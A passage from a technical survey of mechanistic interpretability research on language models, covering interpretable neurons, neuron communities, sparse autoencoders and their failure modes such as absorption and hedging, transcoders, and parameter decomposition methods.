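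More independent support comes from Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They studied what neurons add to a model's internal state as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which explains why it is active for two seemingly unrelated things. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and what a neuron added kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. In practical tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

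Neurons could be fairly clean even if superposition is common elsewhere in a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater than inside the MLPs. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, researchers should look for units in the privileged basis inside an MLP, not in the residual stream's own coordinates.

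### Finding groups of neurons that work together

Even if each neuron has a clear job, a model may need several to do anything recognisable, as the modular addition networks did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Studies of neuron circuits usually start from a task that a person has chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons that recur across ordinary text, then worked out what each group does. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each.

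They began by finding the neurons that mattered most on each of ten million prompts, taken mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For the last token of each prompt, they gave every neuron this score:

score = |activation × slope|

The slope is the rate at which the log-probability of the model's most likely next token changes as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of −0.3 scores 0.6. Shilov and colleagues kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers. To check the method, they looked for neurons that earlier research had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included 17 of the 28 linked to plain addition and 14 of the 15 linked to questions about weekdays.

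Shilov and colleagues next built a graph connecting neurons that often appear in the same top-five lists. Raw counts would be misleading because two common neurons will often appear together by chance. If each appears on 1% of ten million prompts, they should share about 1,000 prompts even if they are unrelated. The researchers therefore connected two neurons only if their shared count was at least eight standard deviations above what chance would produce, which in this example means roughly 1,250 prompts.

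The researchers then used a standard algorithm called Leiden to divide the graph into communities, groups of neurons with strong connections to each other. No single setting for how finely to divide the graph suited every mechanism, so they used six and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared in the lists on more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

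Neurons can appear together without doing anything together, so the last step tested each community by intervention on about ten million new prompts. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities p and the new ones q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

It is zero if nothing changes. If a model gives one word 90% and another 10%, a shift to 80% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.04, and swapping the two has a divergence of 1.76. A community had to pass three tests on a prompt, all in the same set of layers:

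- Necessity: removing the community causes a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, causes a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: removing the community as well, so that only the always-on neurons remain, causes a divergence of at least 0.7.

Without the third test, a community could seem sufficient just because its layers did not matter on that prompt.

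### The "an" community

In English, the word after "an" nearly always starts with a vowel sound. One community of six neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, makes the model follow this rule. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, the most likely next word is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the community on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they sampled without checking whether the community was active:

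| Change in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in probability of the original top token |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most predictions. Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were enough to preserve most of what these MLP blocks contribute after "an". Removing just the six did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because some of the remaining neurons promote words that the six normally suppress. The community is also specific to prompts ending in "an", which made up 99.7% of the 20,339 test prompts on which it passed the three tests.

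This is good evidence that the community has a known role, but the word "sufficient" applies only to the six layers. The attention blocks and the MLP blocks in the other 26 layers ran as usual. The six neurons also overlap in what they do, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and a test of single neurons could have missed the group.

Other communities choose between "is" and "are" after "there", close parentheses, or copy a name from earlier in the text. A group of 42 neurons supports multiplication both in plain arithmetic problems and in conversions from kilometres to miles.

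### How much the communities explain

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. This fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve, so even a prompt counted as "explained" is explained only in part. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 6.7% of the prompts.

Some of this coverage could be luck. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Neurons chosen by activation alone covered about 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups, so a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its importance.

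The communities mostly handle minor details of wording. When a language model sorted them by function, common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31% of the covered prompts, while retrieving facts or computing answers accounted for only 3%. Some of the model's labels may be wrong.

Shilov and colleagues have no explanation of this kind for the other 89.7% of prompts. The model may spread some computations over too many neurons for the method to find. The method also examines only the last token, so for "2+5=" it would miss neurons that process the 2 or the 5 earlier in the prompt. At each setting, the algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Rare behaviours may not appear often enough for the method to detect a pattern. Because of these limitations, the share of prompts with such an explanation could be higher than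 10.3%.

### Training networks to have clearer parts

Researchers can train a network that is more likely to have clear units, instead of searching for them in an ordinary one. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block and trained it on simple children's stories. At each token, the block keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Because so few neurons can be active at a time, training encourages each one to specialise.

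In a test of this result, a language model described 100 neurons from examples that activated them, then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were 86.6% accurate for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached 66.7%, so most of the gain did not come from having more neurons.

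Circuits in the sparse model are also small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one represents hunger, and others raise the score of "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons met the same 95% standard, with a median size of 12.

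The sparse model's main drawback is its size. It needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to reach the same loss. Some of these neurons are dead, meaning they almost never activate. Dead neurons made up 3.5% of the chosen model but 22.9% of a version twice as wide. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts designs could make very wide models practical, but they have only tested their sparse model on simple stories.

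Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced another approach, which makes the connections sparse by forcing most of the weights to be zero and also produces compact circuits. OpenAI released a model of this kind trained on Python code, and Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, searched it for units that respond to programming constructs. To separate a construct from its keyword, Wilam compared real uses of words such as "break" with the same words in comments and text strings. For six simple statements, including "break" and "import", 10 of the 16 most active units in one layer responded to the statement and not to the keyword alone.

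Wilam calls these units neurons, but they are entries in the MLP's output, which would normally be arbitrary coordinates. Treating them as units is easier to defend here because most entries are exactly zero on any given input, and a rotation would destroy that pattern. Wilam did not change any of the units to see whether the model uses them, and nobody has yet shown that the same arrangement exists in ordinary code models.

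Findings from sparse models may not carry over to ordinary models. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP to imitate one from their sparse model, each neuron in the copy mixed together about 150 of the original neurons. This shows that superposition can arise when a network has to compress a sparse computation, but a model that learns directly from text may never have to do that. Their results for ordinary models trained on text in the usual way are harder to reconcile with the claim that neurons are already clean, because descriptions of those models' neurons predicted little better than chance. However, these models are tiny compared with the Qwen models that Cammarata and Tigges studied, so both results could be right if neurons become easier to describe as models grow.

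## Learning units from activations with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of more directions than the activations have dimensions, which researchers need if a network uses superposition. They train the SAE separately from the model, on activations from one place in it. The SAE rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and is only a candidate feature.

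### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They run a large amount of text through the model and collect the vector at each token. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, for example, used 300 million tokens for each SAE that they trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The SAE processes each vector x in two steps:

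Encode: f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decode: x̂ = Df + c

The matrix E and the vector b turn x into one number per latent. A ReLU then turns these numbers into the list of activations, f, most of which are zero. Each column of the matrix D is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, then adds up the results and a fixed vector c. The sum, x̂, is the SAE's approximation of x.

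Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The other term, the L1 penalty, adds an amount for each latent in proportion to its activation, and λ controls the size of the penalty. Researchers supply no labels or list of concepts.

Suppose an SAE has already found the directions of the three features A, B and C, which lie in a plane with 120 degrees between any two. It uses these directions for both encoding and decoding, and its b and c are zero.

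| Active features | Vector x | Latent activations | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| A and B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 1 |

With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for A alone and 0.35 for the pair. The pair's loss is higher because interference between A and B again halves both readings. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the readings for the pair, but the reading for A alone would then be 2 instead of 1. No encoder of this form can give correct readings for both every feature alone and every pair here. The problem is milder in a real model, which has far more dimensions.

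### Choices that shape the dictionary

The L1 penalty makes activations too small even without overlap. When only A is active, a latent with activation f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.1, training pushes the activation toward 0.95 instead of the correct value of 1.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by replacing the penalty with TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term. BatchTopK, a variant, fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 0.3, an activation of 0.2 becomes zero and an activation of 0.5 stays at 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would switch off both latents in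 the second row of the table, so these settings affect which features an SAE can detect as well as the activation values it gives them.

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and Gao's team trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In large dictionaries, many latents die, meaning they stop activating, during training. Up to 90% died in some of the team's runs. The team reduced this to 7% in its largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss.

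A lower loss does not always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could rebuild every vector perfectly by memorising it, giving each vector its own direction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on other measures. Fewer active latents often made the dictionary easier for people to interpret, while more active latents improved reconstruction. The researchers suggest 50 to 150 active latents per token as a compromise.

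The latents an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did have one. The absence of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

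### Imitating a computation instead of a vector

An SAE describes the activations at one point but not how the model gets from there to the next point. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here T(x) is the transcoder's output. Given the text "Michael Jordan plays", an SAE on the block's input would be trained to reconstruct the information about Jordan and sport, while a transcoder would have to turn that information into the vector favouring "basketball".

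Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method to trace connections through MLP blocks. An SAE latent usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own activation function, so the effect of one latent on another across an MLP block changes from input to input. If transcoders replace the blocks, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is a simple product:

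contribution = earlier latent's activation × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

Only the activation depends on the input, so if the dot product of the two directions is 0.5, an earlier activation of 3 always contributes 1.5, before any rescaling of the stream. Researchers can also learn about a latent from weights alone. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it detects Polish and similar surnames.

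Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, so training the units to predict a block's output did not make them harder to interpret. But a transcoder can match a block's output without computing it the way the block's neurons do, so researchers still have to test whether a circuit built from transcoders also exists in the original model.

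A cross-layer transcoder models all the MLP blocks together. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer, using a separate direction for each. Training compares each block's real output with the sum of what latents from that layer and earlier layers write to it. One latent can represent a feature that persists through ten layers, whereas ordinary transcoders might need ten latents. This shortens circuits but can hide intermediate steps that the model takes.

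### Why the loss can favour compound units

Suppose a model represents red by the direction (1, 0) and triangles by the perpendicular direction (0, 1). A red triangle then produces the vector (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild it in two ways:

- Two latents, one for red and one for triangle, each have an activation of 1. The penalty is 2λ.
- One latent for red triangles has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41. The penalty is 1.41λ.

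Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower for the compound latent because its sparsity penalty is smaller. This comparison assumes that every latent's direction has length one. Designers impose this rule because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing its output, by doubling the length of its directions and halving its activations. TopK removes the penalty, but the compound latent still has an advantage because a red triangle takes up one of the k places instead of two.

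Compound latents use up space in the dictionary. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes, which need six latents if the SAE represents them separately and nine if it represents every combination. With ten of each, the numbers are 20 and 100. A small dictionary may have no room for the combinations, but a large one can include them. If the model itself still processes colour and shape separately, the loss favours a description further from the model's own computation.

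### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Feature splitting happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a large dictionary. For example, a latent for mathematical text may split into separate latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responded to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on the best single latent and checking whether adding another clearly improves it. A pluralist may accept either level of detail, but the broader category can disappear from the dictionary even if the model uses it.

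Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to represent a general property but fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. In another SAE for the same model, latent 6510 responded to most tokens starting with "s", but not to "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier used for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

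Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on this contribution. They asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing latent 1085, the latent for "short", had by far the largest effect. After they took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the latent carried the spelling information as well as the word's meaning.

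The cause is the same as with red triangles. Every "short" starts with "s", so the SAE can use one latent instead of two to cover both properties whenever the word appears. To isolate this effect, the researchers built artificial data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with exactly four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. The features were still rare and linear, and the dictionary was the right size, so the hierarchy alone was enough to cause the error.

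Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably misses cases, because it counts absorption only when the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. Researchers still use the first-letter test, and *Tree SAE* (2026) applies it to dictionaries with a hierarchical design. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm, because a latent for deception, for example, could detect most cases but miss one particular kind.

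A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but worsens hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*). Suppose 30% of inputs mention an animal other than a dog, 10% mention a dog, and the SAE has only one latent for both features. Let "animal" be the direction (1, 0) and "dog" be (0, 1), so that an input about a dog produces (1, 1). If the latent points exactly along "animal", the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it towards "dog", to about (0.96, 0.29), reduces the error to 0.07, so the SAE learns a blend that matches neither feature.

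Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, so raising the sparsity penalty does not remove it in a case like this. To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added new latents to a trained dictionary, continued the training and measured how the old latents changed. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute of such links. It lost part of the new latent's direction, which suggests that it had mixed the two. Hedging was much more common in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested, so no dictionary size avoids both faults, at least in standard SAEs.

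### Stitching dictionaries together

Researchers once hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested this by asking whether the latents are complete (none are missing) and atomic (none divide into simpler parts). They call a set of units canonical if it is complete, atomic, and unique.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method called stitching. If a new latent reduces the smaller SAE's error, it adds missing information. If the error rises, the new latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. The researchers could usually predict the result by comparing the new latent's direction with those in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2 Small, they classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller SAE was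 below 0.7.

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE had no counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768. Adding these latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's error rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The larger SAE was also incomplete, since error kept falling with each increase in size, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

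The remaining latents in the larger dictionary mostly represented the same information as the smaller dictionary's latents, but with fewer active at a time. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as a combination of them would. To see whether such latents divide into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions instead of the model's activations. It learned 2,304 meta-latents from a dictionary of 49,152 latents and used about four meta-latents to rebuild each direction.

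A latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". A latent for the Android operating system divided into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that these meta-latents were informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of SAEs with small dictionaries.

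The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its lists of parts leave out much of each latent. A direction for Einstein might also lie close to one for Germany because the model places related things near each other, even if it doesn't build its representation of Einstein from Germany and the other parts. The meta-SAE is also trained to give sparse descriptions, so its parts could themselves be compounds. The results do show that the size of the dictionary strongly affects which units a researcher finds. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

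### What the dictionary leaves out

The difference between x and x̂ is the part of the model's activity that an SAE does not explain. Researchers can measure its effect by replacing x with x̂ in the model and checking how much the loss changes. A common score sets the original model's loss at 100% and the loss after replacing the activations with zeros at 0%. For example, if the loss is 2 with the original activations, 12 with zeros, and 2.2 with x̂, the score is 98%.

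This score can be misleading because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage. The GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2%, but with that SAE in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Gao and colleagues consider the comparison by computing power more natural. They also found that their data fitted better if they assumed some error would remain however large the dictionary became.

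In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this reconstruction error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, which would be unlikely if the error were random noise. A linear function also predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's size. Large and small SAEs tended to have high error on the same tokens.

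Unlike the part of the error that a linear formula could predict, the rest stayed roughly constant in middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well, and its latents were less interpretable. These results make it less likely that the unpredictable part consists only of rare features that a larger dictionary would capture. Some of it may come from features that do not lie along single directions. Both parts of the error worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

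Researchers who build circuits from SAE latents often add the error back as an extra node, which restores the model's original behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues consider this inadequate because the node contains everything the latents do not explain.

### How proponents respond

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) defends the method on theoretical grounds by combining two bodies of theory. One implies that networks trained to classify inputs recover the underlying features, but linearly mixed. The other, compressed sensing, gives conditions under which sparse methods can undo such a mixture. Together they give good reason to expect that sparse methods can find real features, but they do not guarantee that a particular SAE will. The four-feature experiment shows that SAE training can favour a wrong answer even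 with simple data.

Others have changed the training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. The first few latents must rebuild x on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

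loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest group and x̂ₙ is the reconstruction from all the latents. Limiting the number of active latents can keep the dictionary sparse. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, a separate "Lily" latent appeared and the general one stopped responding to that name. Nesting discourages this because, if the general latent is in the smallest group and the "Lily" latent is not, the general latent has to respond to "Lily" for the smallest group to reconstruct it.

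Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption in their nested dictionaries, with slightly worse reconstruction. They conclude that simple changes in training can reduce faults that had seemed fundamental. The larger comparison by Karvonen and colleagues supports this. Nested dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Their performance generally held steady or improved as they grew, while most other designs became worse at separating concepts. The advantage was clear in Gemma 2 2B, but it did not appear on one of the main measures in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

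The smallest groups in a nested SAE are themselves narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving less weight to the smaller groups. This improved several scores, but no single set of weights removed both faults for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not ensure that another training run will produce the same latents.

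Researchers can also defend SAEs more modestly, without searching for one correct dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Individual latents can be useful. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that identified grammatical sentences more accurately than the official labels in a standard test set. They also object that an SAE divides up the activations, while the mechanisms that produce and transform those activations are in the model's weights. Even with a perfect dictionary, researchers would still have to work out how the weights compute each latent.

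## Learning units from the weights

Because a network's mechanisms are in its weights, some researchers look for units there instead of in the activations. A transcoder models a computation, but it replaces the network's own function with a new one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the replacement is much wider than the MLP block it imitates and often has a different activation function, so it may compute things that the block could not. A researcher who understands a transcoder latent still doesn't know which of the network's weights to edit, and can't easily predict from the transcoder how the network will behave on a different kind of text.

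Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. The sum of any subset of these parts is a set of weights that the same architecture can run. The method also works on attention blocks, which have been difficult for SAEs and transcoders.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Changing those weights would change the output on text that depends on this fact, but even setting them to zero would not affect the output on other text. If most of what a network has learned works like this, researchers can look for mechanisms by finding parts of the weights that matter on some inputs and not on others.

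### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which takes the dot product of the input with a reading vector v and multiplies a writing vector u by the result. Its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ.

For example, here are two ways to write a two-by-two matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, with a semicolon between rows:

[2 0; 1 3] = [2 0; 1 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

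[2 0; 1 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 3]

The first line splits the matrix by columns. One piece reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), and the other reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 3). The second line splits it by rows. Both sums are exact, but the pieces behave differently:

| Input | Output of the matrix | Outputs of the column pieces | Outputs of the row pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) and (0, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
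| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) and (0, 3) | (0, 0) and (0, 3) |
| (3, −1) | (6, 0) | (6, 3) and (0, −3) | (6, 0) and (0, 0) |

If the network only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split is better, because each input needs only one piece. If it receives (0, 1) and (3, −1), the row split is better for the same reason. The matrix alone does not determine which split is better, so the method has to measure how the network uses its weights on real inputs.

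A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single matrix. A parameter component is a part of the weights that researchers propose as one mechanism, and it may combine subcomponents from several matrices. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For example, the matrix that stores three features in a plane has only two rows but can have three subcomponents, one for each column.

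### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for parameter components:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any selection that includes the needed components gives the same output, whichever others it also includes.
- Each component is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

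The rule about selections excludes lookup tables, which reproduce the network's output without revealing how the network works. Someone could build one by creating a separate component for every text in the training data, tuning each to reproduce the network's output on its own text, and adding one more component to make the sum correct. Each text would then need only one component, and removing all the others at once would leave the output unchanged. This scheme fails the rule because adding the components for other texts would disrupt the output.

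The rule also covers components that cancel each other out. If removing both has no effect but removing either one changes the output, both count as needed. If a decomposition passes, researchers can combine explanations, because the components needed for one text together with those needed for another should still give the right output on both.

### From attributions to random removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each component was as large as the whole network. For every input, they used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. They added up the k components with the highest estimates and trained this sum to give the same output as the network. They also trained all the components to add up to the original weights, and penalised any that spanned more directions or layers than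 necessary. In three toy networks, APD recovered the mechanisms the researchers expected, with small errors.

APD had three serious faults. A hundred components took up a hundred times as much memory as the network. Researchers had to choose k in advance, and a poor choice spoiled the result. Gradient estimates are often inaccurate, and a wrong estimate made APD train the wrong component.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three that June. Their method, SPD, learns rank-one subcomponents, which need far less memory. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but a subcomponent of it needs only 2,000 numbers. SPD also replaces k and the gradient estimates with a learned score called causal importance. For each input, small trained networks give every subcomponent a score g between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that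 removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and a score of 1 means that all of it must stay. To test the scores, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0.95, it can lose up to 5% of its strength, and if g is 0, it can end up anywhere between fully off and fully on. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high scores, so a subcomponent should score highly only if the network needs it.

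SPD worked better than APD on the toy networks. In one that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD had 20 subcomponents available. Five matched the five columns of the weight matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The five had nearly the correct length, while APD's had been about 10% too short. When the researchers inserted a two-by-two identity matrix into the network to test for unnecessary splitting, SPD used only two subcomponents for it, although it could have used more.

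Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD had divided the network's output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function, but SPD treated it as a single block with 50 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. They had not been sure beforehand which result was right, so the ground truth was not fully known even for a network this small.

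*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. The original scores depended on one position at a time, so both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" could get the same score even if only the second mattered. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network that takes the rest of the text into account. They then decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing subcomponents specific to one athlete made the model less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. With so few examples, training can write a new computation into weights that the examples don't use. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random subset of the matrices at a time.

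### Why adversarial removal is a stricter test

Random removal mostly tests typical cases. Suppose a decomposition marks 100 subcomponents as unneeded, of which 50 raise the score for "basketball" by 0.1 each and 50 lower it by 0.1 each. The score is the same whether all 100 are kept or all are removed, because their effects cancel. If each is given a random strength between 0 and 1, the score typically shifts by about 0.3. But keeping the 50 that raise the score and removing the other 50 shifts it by 5, and random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

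The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations with an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible. Training changes the subcomponents and their scores to reduce the resulting error. The optimiser cannot weaken a subcomponent with a score of 1. VPD also uses random removal, partly because training can stall early without it.

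Bushnaq and colleagues show the difference on "The princess lost", where their model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. They searched for small sets of subcomponents that preserve this prediction, once with adversarial removal and once without:

| Set of subcomponents | Probability of "her" using the set's scores directly | With random removal of the rest | With adversarial removal of the rest |
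|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without an adversary | 89.5% | 96.9% | below 0.05% |
| 150, found with an adversary | 100% | 99.9% | 44.3% |

The six subcomponents seem to explain the prediction, and they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But they don't suppress parts of the network that favour other words, so the prediction fails once the optimiser switches those parts back on. The larger set is more robust but still incomplete.

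Requiring a decomposition to withstand every possible combination may be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms add small amounts of interference that normally cancel out, as with the 100 subcomponents above. An optimiser that chose a new combination for every text would exploit this interference even if the decomposition were good. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same combination for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find faults that recur. They do not know how robust a decomposition needs to be.

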